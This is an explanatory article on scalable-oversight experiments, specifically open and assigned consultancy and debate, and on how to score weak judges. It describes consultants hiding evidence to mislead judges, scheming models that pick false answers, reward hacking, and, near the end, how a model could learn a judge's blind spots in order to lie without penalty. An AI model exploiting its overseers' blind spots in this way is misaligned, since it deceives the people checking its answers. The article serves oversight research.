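# Open consultancy and open debate: oversight experiments in which the model chooses which answer to defend

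## Consultancy, debate and who picks the answer

Open consultancy and open debate are procedures for checking the answers of an AI model that knows more, or reasons better, than its judge. The model chooses which answer to a question it will defend, and the judge, either a person or another model, reads its case. Both procedures belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weak overseer can supervise a stronger system. They are variants of older procedures in which the experimenter tells the model which answer to defend.

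Open consultancy and open debate address a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training yields a model that sounds truthful but may not be, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Researchers often describe this situation as a powerful but untrusted model facing a weaker but trusted judge, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) do in *Confirmation bias*. "Untrusted" means that the procedure should hold up even if the model is mistaken or argues in bad faith, not that anyone has caught it lying.

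### Questions with known answers

Experimenters must be able to count the judge's mistakes to tell whether a procedure works, so they use questions with an answer key that the judge never sees. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict matches the key.

Testing oversight on tasks with an answer key is deliberately artificial. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring). In the runs with a judge, they used the key only for measurement, because anyone who had a key for a real task would train on it directly and not need a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose programming problems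 and grid puzzles because a program can check the answers, which lets them check the judge too. They eventually want to oversee work that has no key, such as research planning and experimental design, and they describe it as a hypothesis that results will carry over to such work.

The experimenter also needs a judge who is weaker than the model, and one of two ways to get one is to withhold information from the judge. In an extractive task, the question concerns a text that the model can read and the judge cannot, so the judge depends on the passages the model chooses to quote. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Their experts were mostly people, many from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters a turn, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.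 The software highlighted real quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge was almost no help, and judges nearly always started close to 50/50.

The other way is to use a less able judge and let it see everything. In these closed tasks, the strong model and the weak one get the same physics or arithmetic question, with no hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used three extractive tasks, five closed ones and one that combined text with images. The distinction between extractive and closed tasks matters for interpreting results because one well-chosen quotation can close a gap created by hidden text, while a gap in ability is harder to close. The judge may have the decisive step of a proof in front of it and still not follow it. Kenton and colleagues expect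 the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include many differences of ability, which makes extractive tasks an incomplete model of it.

### Where debate came from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced debate as an oversight method. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed these considerations unaided but can follow them one at a time. The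 method depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth and defend it well.

In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism because no player has the job of fooling the human, so training does not explicitly teach deception. In their own experiment, however, they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. The agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which had to identify the digit from a handful of pixels. The researchers reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to play well would learn it. They also had no agents that could outthink a human judge on most tasks, so they proposed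 replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the agents information that the judge lacked. Extractive tasks still work this way.

Debate researchers first used fixed sides as a testing device. Five years later, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which has no second debater, as a comparison to find out what the second debater contributes.

### One question under each protocol

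In an invented example, the strong model has read a long story that the judge has not. A pilot in the story turns her ship around, and the question is why. Option A is that the fuel is leaking. Option B, the correct answer, is that she has found a stowaway.

Under direct question answering, the judge picks A or B with no help, and on this question it can do little more than guess. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also ran a version in which the judge reads the text itself, which shows how well a judge of that ability can do with full information. Researchers can also ask the strong model the same question directly, to see which answer it gives when nobody tells it what to argue.

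Assigned consultancy adds a strong model, the consultant, and a coin flip decides which answer it defends. If the coin lands on A, the consultant has to argue for a fuel leak. It might quote a line about a warning light on the gauge and leave out the later line in which the light turns out to be faulty. The judge asks questions, reads the replies and chooses between A and B. Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead ran every question twice, once for each answer. With either method, the consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it does no better than chance.

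In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend to the judge, instead of being assigned one by a coin flip. Having read the story, it will probably pick B, but it may pick A, either because it misread the text or to mislead the judge. The judge would see much the same argument in either case. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

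Assigned debate uses two copies of the strong model, one told to defend A and the other B. In Kenton and colleagues (2024), the copies debated for three rounds by default, speaking either simultaneously or in turn. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. In the example, the hope is that when one copy cites the warning light, the other can quote the line about the fault.

In open debate, which the same study introduced, one debater, the protagonist, chooses which answer to defend, and the other, the antagonist, gets the remaining answer. If the protagonist picks B, the antagonist must argue for the fuel leak, even though it is the same model and would also have said B if asked on its own. Open debate is therefore more restrictive than the game Irving and colleagues described, in which both agents could say "stowaway".

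Kenton and colleagues (2024) built their open protocols by reusing runs in which the model had been assigned an answer to defend. For open consultancy, they kept only the runs where the assigned answer matched the one the model had given under direct question answering. For open debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. No model chose what to argue within a run. The procedure stands in for a model that argues for what it believes, but it cannot capture one that picks a side because that side will be easier to argue convincingly.

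Proposer-critic debate drops the two preset options. The proposer gets only the question and writes its own answer, a critic responds, and the judge rules the answer right or wrong. A wrong answer is therefore the model's own mistake, whereas in the other protocols it came from a list. The critic's role varies between versions. In the one Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic is free to agree or disagree, and proposer and critic can both win or both lose. Their version of open consultancy is the same arrangement without the critic. In an earlier study, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) also tried two proposers at once, each with its own solution, and allowed the judge to find both right or both wrong, which is impossible when exactly one of two options is right.

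Kenton and colleagues (2026) gave the critic and the proposer opposing rewards. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times, and if six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They tried prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions and, separately, to present the strongest evidence against whatever the proposer had written. The reward rule was the same under both prompts, so a critic that conceded a correct answer lost reward by doing so.

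### Two meanings of "open consultancy"

The term "open consultancy" comes from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which proposes it as a way of training a model. The model picks a side and writes a justification. The judge reads both and states how likely the side is to be correct, and that probability is the model's reward. Repeated over many questions, this trains the model to be as convincing as it can. The judge is not used after training. Instead, the model is given a new question and asked to pick the side it would have to justify if it were still in training, and its pick is the final answer. In what Roger calls regular consultancy, by contrast, the side is chosen at random both during and after training, and the judge's verdict is the final answer.

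An answer's convincingness is the probability the judge gives it after reading the best case the strong model can make for it. Roger bets that the true answer is usually the more convincing one. If so, a model trained to convince the judge will usually pick the true answer, even when it would otherwise choose a different one.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) borrowed the name for a looser setup. Their consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway and has not been trained to be persuasive, and the judge gives the final answer. Recchia and colleagues explain the difference in a footnote and say their own experiments are closer to the looser version. Elasky and colleagues also use the looser version.

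The two readings can give opposite results on the same question. Suppose the model correctly picks the stowaway, but the judge reads its case and gives that answer only a 40% chance. On the looser reading, the final answer is the fuel leak, which counts as an error. On Roger's reading, nobody consults the judge after training, so the final answer is the stowaway. During training, the 40% is the model's reward, and if a case for the leak would have earned 60%, training will push the model towards the leak.

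Accuracy figures for "open consultancy" can therefore measure either how often a model trained to convince picks the correct answer, or how often a weak judge reaches the correct answer after hearing from a model without that training. A low score on the second measure does not refute Roger's claim about the first, though it is evidence about how good a reward the judge would provide.

Most experiments in this area are inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt the models to play their roles but do not train them on the judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Scheming is a different danger, in which a model behaves well in training or testing so that it can pursue other aims later.

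| Protocol | Who picks the answer | Must anyone oppose it? | Whose word is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The judge | No | The judge's |
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter, half right and half wrong | No | The judge's |
| Open consultancy, Roger | The strong model, trained to convince | No | The strong model's |
| Open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues (2024) | The strong model, prompted only | No | The judge's |
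| Assigned debate | The experimenter, one answer for each debater | Yes | The judge's |
| Open debate | The protagonist | Yes, the antagonist | The judge's |
| Proposer-critic debate, Elasky and colleagues | The proposer, in its own words | No, the critic may agree | The judge's, ruling the answer right or wrong |
| Proposer-critic debate, Kenton and colleagues (2026) | The proposer, in its own words | The critic earns more when the judge rejects it | The proposer's; the judge's ruling is the reward |

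## The case for assigning the answer at random

Researchers devised assigned consultancy as a fair comparison for debate, not as a way of getting advice, which would be wrong half the time. In a debate, the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer. A coin flip puts the judge of a single consultant in the same position, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the judge's ability to tell a good case from a bad one.

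### A worst case of human feedback

Michael and colleagues describe assigned consultancy as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, one non-expert hears from one expert and can't simply trust what the expert says. Feedback training produces dishonesty only where dishonesty earns a higher score. One early documented form is sycophancy, in which a model repeats the opinions it infers its user holds. Experimenters who wait for such behaviour to appear in current models may get only a few mild examples, but if they assign answers by coin flip, they can produce as many cases of a model defending a wrong answer as they want.

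The same researchers point out that the comparison is inexact in two ways. A model trained on feedback is not instructed to lie, and it may well be right more than half the time. They accepted the second mismatch so that debate and consultancy would both start from even odds.

### How deference changes the score

The base rate, p, is the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer. Let t be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and r the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. Then

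accuracy = pt + (1 − p)r

A judge with t = 0.8 and r = 0.6 scores 70% when a coin flip assigns the answer, making p 0.5. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 78%, though it has become no better at judging. A second judge who accepts everything without reading it has t = 1 and r = 0, so its accuracy equals p. It scores 50% under the coin flip and 90% when the consultant chooses, 12 points higher than the judge who reads the arguments.

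A judge is more accurate than blind deference only when r/(1 − t) is greater than p/(1 − p). For the example judge the left side is 3, so it beats deference only when the consultant is right less than 75% of the time. At a base rate of 90%, the left side would have to exceed 9. Even a judge who caught every wrong answer would then lose to deference if it also rejected a fifth of the right ones, because it would score 82%. The example judge still catches six in ten wrong answers, while deference catches none, but this adds little to its accuracy because the consultant is wrong on only a tenth of the questions.

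This can't happen at p = 0.5, because accuracy is then the plain average of t and r. A judge who ignores the argument scores 50%, whether it always agrees, always disagrees or guesses.

A researcher from one of the teams that ran 50/50 experiments defended random assignment in a reply to *Open consultancy*, Roger's proposal to let the model pick its side. The researcher argued that if a model trained on human feedback is right 90% of the time, anyone can defer to it and score 90% "while not supervising it at all", which isn't possible in a debate that starts with no prior. The researcher agreed that nobody should use 50/50 consultancy to answer real questions. The experiments were meant to measure how much useful information a supervisor gets from a method, and the effect is easiest to see when the supervisor starts with none. A question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. At odds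 of nine to one, only about 0.47 bits remain, so every method can add less information and differences between methods are harder to detect.

Even odds also give equal amounts of data on right and wrong answers. At a base rate of 90%, the judge sees only ten wrong answers in 100 questions, and an estimate of r from ten cases has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Fifty wrong answers would reduce the standard error to about 7 points, but collecting them at that base rate takes 500 questions. Needing that many questions is a real constraint with human judges. Michael and colleagues, for example, gathered 96 consultancies with human consultants.

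The formula treats t and r as fixed, but for people they probably aren't. A judge who discovers that the consultant is right nine times in ten should accept the consultant's answer unless there is strong evidence against it, so the judge's score partly reflects how well it has guessed the base rate. A related worry in the reply is that human judges may find it harder to stay calibrated (a calibrated judge is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence). The reply also suggests that once a model became reliable, overseers would concentrate on the cases where it goes wrong, which would push the base rate among the cases they check back towards 50%. This is probably the best reason to think that even odds are more than a laboratory convenience, although it assumes that overseers can find those cases.

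### Human consultants and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both experts and judges. A consultant could write 1,500 characters a turn, 500 of them quotation. This was twice a debater's allowance, so a round contained the same amount of text under either protocol. After each turn, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or continued. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which rewarded honest probabilities, minus 0.05 for every extra round.

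Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24 points, worse than the −1 they would have scored by declaring even odds at the start and stopping.

When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, it fooled the judge 40% of the time, so r was 0.6. If wrong answers made up half the sessions, as the coin flip was meant to ensure, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that t was about 0.88. When the researchers ran both protocols with GPT-4 as the expert, the pattern reversed. Judges were right in 87% of the sessions in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of those in which it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a badly told lie,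 while an honest but unimpressive consultant never quite removes their doubt.

Under the coin flip, judges were more accurate with GPT-4 (80%) than with human consultants (74%). With the same rates and a base rate of 90%, the formula gives about 85% with human consultants and 75% with GPT-4. Always accepting the consultant's answer would be right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore can't establish which consultants are more dangerous unless the base rate is known. The fall in r from 0.87 with GPT-4 to 0.6 with human consultants shows that the human consultants are more dangerous, and assigning answers by coin flip is an easy way to measure r.

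The team also read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had evidence available and used it badly. As models improve and become more skilled experts, the first kind of failure should become more common and the second less common. The comparison between GPT-4 and people only weakly supports this prediction, because the team found no significant difference between the AI conditions and either human condition.

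### What happens as consultants get more persuasive

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the science-fiction questions and the hidden text but replaced the human experts with language models, whose persuasiveness they could increase. Their main technique was best-of-N sampling, in which the expert writes N versions of an argument and a second model, which like the judge can't see the story, selects the one it rates most persuasive. When the judges were language models, the researchers ran each consultancy twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and averaged the results. Consultants could write up to 300 words per argument and debaters up to 150, over three rounds.

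When GPT-4-Turbo experts chose the best of 16 arguments, human judges scored 88% on debates and 78% on consultancies, compared with 60% with no help. Language-model judges scored 76% on debates but only 54% on consultancies, compared with 48% with no help. The human figures come from 21 judges who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

Judge accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive but fell as the consultants did. Selection helped consultants with a wrong answer more than consultants with a right one. Khan and colleagues attribute this to human feedback, which had already trained the models to argue well for true answers and poorly for false ones, leaving more room to improve the false arguments. In the terms used above, r fell faster than t rose. A consultant that convinces the judge every time produces t = 1 and r = 0, so under a coin flip the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. If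 that same consultant chose its own answers and was right on 90% of them, the judge's accuracy would be 90%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that the judge no longer exercised any control.

Two other findings fit this account. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the language-model judge raised its accuracy on debates by 4 points and slightly lowered it on consultancies. Replacing the judge with a stronger model helped a lot with debates but hardly at all with consultancies, since even a better judge can't use evidence that nobody shows it. Khan and colleagues read the consultancies in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. The judge can't tell whether a consultant offers no contrary quotation because none exists or because it is hiding one. In another 14%, the judge had accepted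 the consultant's answer without seeing any plausible evidence. Longer sessions helped somewhat, because repeated questioning made consultants defending the wrong answer less persuasive.

These results come from models of the GPT-4 generation and from one kind of task, in which the judge lacks a text. The experimenters raised persuasiveness by selecting among arguments, without training the consultants, so the decline shows which way approval pushes a consultant but doesn't show how far training would push it.

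Akbir Khan, the first author, later used similar reasoning against Roger's proposal in a comment on the post. He doubted that truth has any built-in advantage when the judge hears only one side. He wrote that he could make a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who saw only one of them would accept it. On questions where the false case is more convincing, a model that wants to mislead will argue for the false answer every time if it can choose, but a coin flip lets it do so only half the time. Roger had granted a narrower point, that if both cases are equally convincing, free choice lets a hostile model make every final answer wrong, while a coin flip keeps accuracy at 50%. He added that anyone who knew a question was like that should toss a coin without consulting a model. That is true, but an overseer often won't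 know which questions are like that, and a model that knows more than the overseer may be able to tell.

### Judges who already have a view

The judges in both story experiments began with no opinion, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already had one. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that a US ban in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that the United States had funded exploratory research and then dropped it as unviable. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued for one statement as a consultant or played two debaters, each defending one of the statements. The researchers recruited 507 people across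 five conditions and asked each to choose a statement before and after the session. Roughly half began with the right general belief about their topic.

Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among those in assigned consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is not a statistically significant change. The result agrees with the two earlier studies, though this task had no hidden text and a far more capable model made the arguments.

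The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than a 16-point gain and a 2.5-point loss suggest. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, below chance, so it had more room to improve. By the end the groups were about 9 points apart. The percentages imply groups of roughly 92 and 80 people, and at that size a 9-point gap could easily be luck, so the improvement within the debate group is the firmer finding.

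Carro and colleagues found that consultancy made judges more confident but no more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found something similar in 448 debates and 448 consultancies on claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a consultancy gained 20.0% in confidence, compared with 9.9% after a debate. If a developer trained a model on such judgements, the added confidence would reward a false answer more strongly.

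The results were different for AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4, judging with no belief planted in its instructions, already chose the right statement about 84% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 77% after assigned consultancy, and from 85% to 79% after debate, though the Debate drop narrowly missed significance. Consultancy can hurt a judge that already knows most of the answers, because an honest consultant has little to teach it and a dishonest one can mislead it. GPT-5.2, by contrast, improved from 85% to 90% after debate. Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is therefore well supported for human judges and for judges who lack a text, but unsettled for AI judges that already know a good deal.

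### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Critics of random assignment object that it gives debate too weak a baseline to beat. Zachary Kenton, who co-led the Google DeepMind experiments, said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debate should be expected to win on most tasks, because the judge sees both sides and ought to be better informed. Roger likens assigned consultancy to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that finding that debate beats assigned consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They think this is worth knowing but of little use for working out which protocol is best.

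In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were correct about 88% of the time when the human consultant defended the right answer, slightly more often than in debates. Debate's whole advantage came from the other half of the sessions, in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. If the consultant had defended the right answer about 86% of the time, and the judges' t and r had stayed the same, consultancy would have matched debate's 84% accuracy. This estimate is rough because it rests on 96 sessions and assumes that judges wouldn't change their habits, but many current models are right more than 86% of the time on questions of this difficulty.

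The design does not guarantee that debate wins, though. When GPT-4 supplied the arguments for Michael and colleagues, consultancy did as well as debate, and Carro and colleagues found no advantage for debate with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A single consultant that lies badly can leave the judge as well informed as two debaters would, because catching the lie on a two-option question reveals the answer. An opponent is worth adding when the experts lie well and the judge can't check their claims, and assigning the answer by coin flip lets an experimenter test whether those conditions hold.

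The objection is stronger against some uses of the comparison than others. In his exchange with the debate researcher, Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline", a check for people trying to make debate work. Someone deciding how to get answers from an untrusted expert needs to compare debate with the best available alternative, which Roger argues is a consultant free to choose its side. If debate beats assigned consultancy by ten points in a study, that shows an opponent helps a judge when the consultant may be defending a wrong answer, but it isn't an estimate of how much debate would add to a model that is usually right.

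### Scores that allow uneven base rates

Experimenters who let the model choose its answer lose the even split, but they can keep some of its benefits by changing how they score the judge. The simplest change is to report t and r separately, as Michael and colleagues did when they split accuracy by whether the consultant was right. The average of t and r, often called balanced accuracy, equals the judge's accuracy under coin-flip assignment, whatever the base rate. The example judge scores 70% on this measure, and a judge who always defers scores 50%.

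Macro-F1 also weights the classes of right and wrong answers equally. It takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, then averages the two. At a base rate of 90%, the example judge rejects 60% of wrong answers (its recall for that class). It also rejects a fifth of the far more numerous right answers, so only a quarter of its rejections are justified (its precision). The harmonic mean of 0.60 and 0.25 is 0.35. For right answers the figure is 0.87, so the average is 0.61. Blind deference gets 0.95 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.47.

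The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts correlate with the truth, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If a judge accepts everything, its verdicts don't vary, so the coefficient is undefined, and analysts set it to 0 by convention.

| Score | Example judge, p = 0.5 | Example judge, p = 0.9 | Blind deference, p = 0.5 | Blind deference, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
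| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 50% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |

All three alternatives rank the attentive judge above deference at both base rates, but only balanced accuracy stays the same when the base rate changes. Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient drop for the example judge at 90% because most of its rejections there are mistakes, which is a problem for anyone relying on its verdicts. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure of how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and the other two are better measures of how useful its verdicts would be in practice. None of the three makes up for a shortage of wrong answers. If a run contains ten, r is uncertain by the same 15 points, which makes every score that uses r uncertain too.

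Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing the judge's accuracy with the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They show the problem with accuracy through an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school-level mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would be more accurate than most serious protocols while providing no oversight. To calculate the agent score difference, the experimenter runs each question twice, first with the model arguing for the true answer and then for the false one, and records the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer each time. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.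 If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer in the first run and 0.6 to the false one in the second, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0.

This score is more like the coin flip than the criticism might suggest. Like assigned consultancy, it requires the model to argue for both answers on instruction. If the judge gives plain verdicts instead of probabilities, the corresponding quantity is t − (1 − r), the rate at which the judge accepts true answers minus the rate at which it accepts false ones. For the example judge, this difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and coin-flip accuracy is 50% plus half of it. The new score's main contribution is to tie the measurement to training, since a model trained to win the judge's approval does better by telling the truth when the difference is positive and by lying when it is negative.

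In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the score whose maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and the speaking order. A judge who saw no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument and asked no questions scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers conclude that conversation with a consultant exposes a weak judge to manipulation. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which were different for the consultants and the models that wrote a single argument. The consultants were told that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

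An average can also hide the questions that matter most. A protocol might reward truth on 99 questions but strongly reward a lie on the hundredth, and a capable model could learn to recognise that question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work examine a protocol's lowest agent score differences as well as the mean.

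## The case for letting the model choose

Assigning the model a side by coin flip discards its own sense of which answer is easier to defend, which the overseer might be able to use. Fabien Roger proposed using it in March 2024 in *Open consultancy*, a post for people who want correct answers from a model that knows more than they do and may be scheming. Although such a model could deliberately choose the wrong answer, Roger argues that letting it choose is usually a better way to get answers than assigned consultancy, and sometimes better than debate, as long as developers train the model to be as convincing as possible. The post originally had "always" instead of "usually".

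### From convincing to correct

In Roger's training loop, the model's reward is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model chose to defend. Write c for the convincingness of the right answer, w for the convincingness of the wrong one, and q for how often the model picks the right one. The average reward is then

qc + (1 − q)w = w + q(c − w)

If c is greater than w, the reward rises with q, so training pushes the model towards always picking the right answer. If w is greater, training pushes it towards always picking the wrong one. With c at 0.7 and w at 0.6, a model averages 0.7 if it always defends the right answer and 0.6 if it always defends the wrong one. The formula doesn't include the model's motives, so a scheming model that wants to spread a falsehood still gets 0.1 less reward each time it defends one, and reinforcement learning makes a behaviour rarer when it gets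 less reward than the alternative.

This loop teaches the model to pick whichever answer is more convincing, without checking whether it is true. The argument therefore depends on Roger's bet that the more convincing answer is usually the true one.

For assigned consultancy, suppose that the judge accepts an answer as often as its convincingness suggests, so 70% of the time at 0.7. The judge then accepts right answers at rate c and rejects wrong ones at rate 1 − w, and under a coin flip its accuracy is the average of the two:

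accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(c − w)

At 0.7 and 0.6, assigned consultancy is right 55% of the time, while a fully trained open consultant is right every time.

| Convincingness of the right answer | Convincingness of the wrong answer | Assigned consultancy | Trained open consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 55% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% to 100%, as the model prefers |
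| 0.55 | 0.65 | 45% | 0% |

Both procedures do better than chance under the same condition, that c is greater than w, which is what Roger means when he says that open consultancy is as robust against scheming as assigned consultancy. But letting the model choose magnifies whatever advantage exists. A small edge for the truth makes every answer right, and a small edge for the falsehood makes every answer wrong, though the same edge for the falsehood would lower the accuracy of assigned consultancy by only 5 points.

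The 55% depends on how the judge turns a probability into a verdict. A judge who accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both the 0.7 case and the 0.6 case, and score exactly 50%. A judge who knew that right answers to such questions get about 0.7 could reject anything lower and score 100%. Roger notes in a footnote that assigned consultancy can also always find the right answer, but only if the judge is calibrated well enough to know how convincing a right answer should be. Open consultancy doesn't need this calibration, because the model compares the cases and the judge only has to rate the better one slightly higher.

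Real training doesn't make the model's choice certain, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a formula for the cases between random and certain choice. It uses the agent score difference, their measure of how much better a model scores by arguing for the truth. The odds that the model picks the truth are e raised to the power of that difference divided by β, where β is how weakly the model responds to reward. At 0.7 and 0.6, the difference between the logarithms is about 0.15, so the model picks the right answer 54% of the time with β at 1 and 96% of the time with β at 0.05. As β approaches zero, the model becomes Roger's fully trained consultant, and as β grows without limit, its choice becomes random. Random assignment and free choice are therefore two ends of one scale, and a model moves along it as it learns what the judge rewards.

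### An average edge is not enough

In the consultancy experiments of Khan and colleagues, language-model judges were 54% accurate. Since c − w is twice the accuracy minus one, this implies that they accepted right answers about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones on average. Human judges were 78% accurate, which implies a gap of about 56 points.

Both gaps support Roger's argument, but his condition applies to each question separately. An 8-point average could mean that the truth is 8 points more convincing on every question, in which case a trained open consultant would never be wrong. It could also mean that the truth is 50 points more convincing on three questions in ten and 10 points less convincing on the other seven. Assigned consultancy would still score 54%, but an open consultant who could tell the two kinds of question apart would score 30%. Free choice can therefore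 do worse than random assignment even when the truth is more convincing on average, which is one reason to say "usually" rather than "always".

The same model would score 100% if it couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart. It would then have to adopt one policy for all of them, and telling the truth gets more reward on average. Roger's argument is stronger when the model is unsure how the judge will react, and two of his three toy models depend on that uncertainty.

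### When the model can't predict the judge

In one toy model, a noisy judge gives each answer a convincingness score, which averages slightly above zero for the right answer (ε) and equally far below zero for the wrong one (−ε). Each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation, σ, much larger than ε. In debate, the side with the higher score wins. The difference between the two scores averages 2ε and has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the right side wins with probability Φ(√2ε/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If ε is a tenth of σ, the right side wins 56% of the time. But the consultant has to choose a side before seeing the scores. It expects the right answer to score higher on every question, so it always picks the right answer.

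The model can learn even an edge this small, because training averages over many questions. After 200 attempts at telling the truth and 200 at lying, the two average scores would differ by about two standard errors. Debate could recover some of the loss by asking the judge for several verdicts, provided the noise changes from one reading to the next. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, such as misunderstanding the same passage every time.

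Roger describes the assumptions of this toy model as somewhat unrealistic, and his result is very sensitive to one of them, that the model can't predict any of the noise. A model that can predict part of the noise will pick whichever answer it expects to do better with the judge. With ε still a tenth of σ, predicting 1% of the noise's variance reduces the consultant's accuracy from 100% to 92%, and predicting a quarter of it reduces accuracy to 61%. A consultant that could predict all of it would be right 56% of the time, the same as debate. The consultant's advantage over debate therefore comes from the model's inability to predict its judge, and that advantage should shrink as models get better at predicting judges.

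Roger later made a related point about an easy experiment he found somewhat interesting, in which the model would write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge rated highest. He warned that this would in effect give the consultant a perfect model of the judge, which current models lack, and so remove the benefit of that limitation.

His next toy model makes the uncertainty more concrete. The consultant has to quote from a long text, as in the science-fiction experiments, but the judge reads only Spanish and very few of the texts, say 2%, are in Spanish. The judge is certain when it can read a quotation that supports the right answer, and otherwise gives each answer 50%. Debate is therefore right on the Spanish texts and on half of the rest, or 51% of the time. The consultant has no information about the judge's Spanish, only evidence that the judge sometimes recognises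 the truth for no apparent reason. Defending the right answer earns 0.51 on average and defending the wrong one can't earn more than 0.50, so the consultant defends the right answer every time in case the judge can read the text.

If the consultant learned that language was the cause, it could predict that both answers earn 0.50 on 98% of the texts. A hostile model could then lie on all of those texts without losing any reward. An overseer who relies on this effect would have to hide the judge's blind spots from a model that is rewarded for finding them over many thousands of questions.

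### Reasoning before choosing

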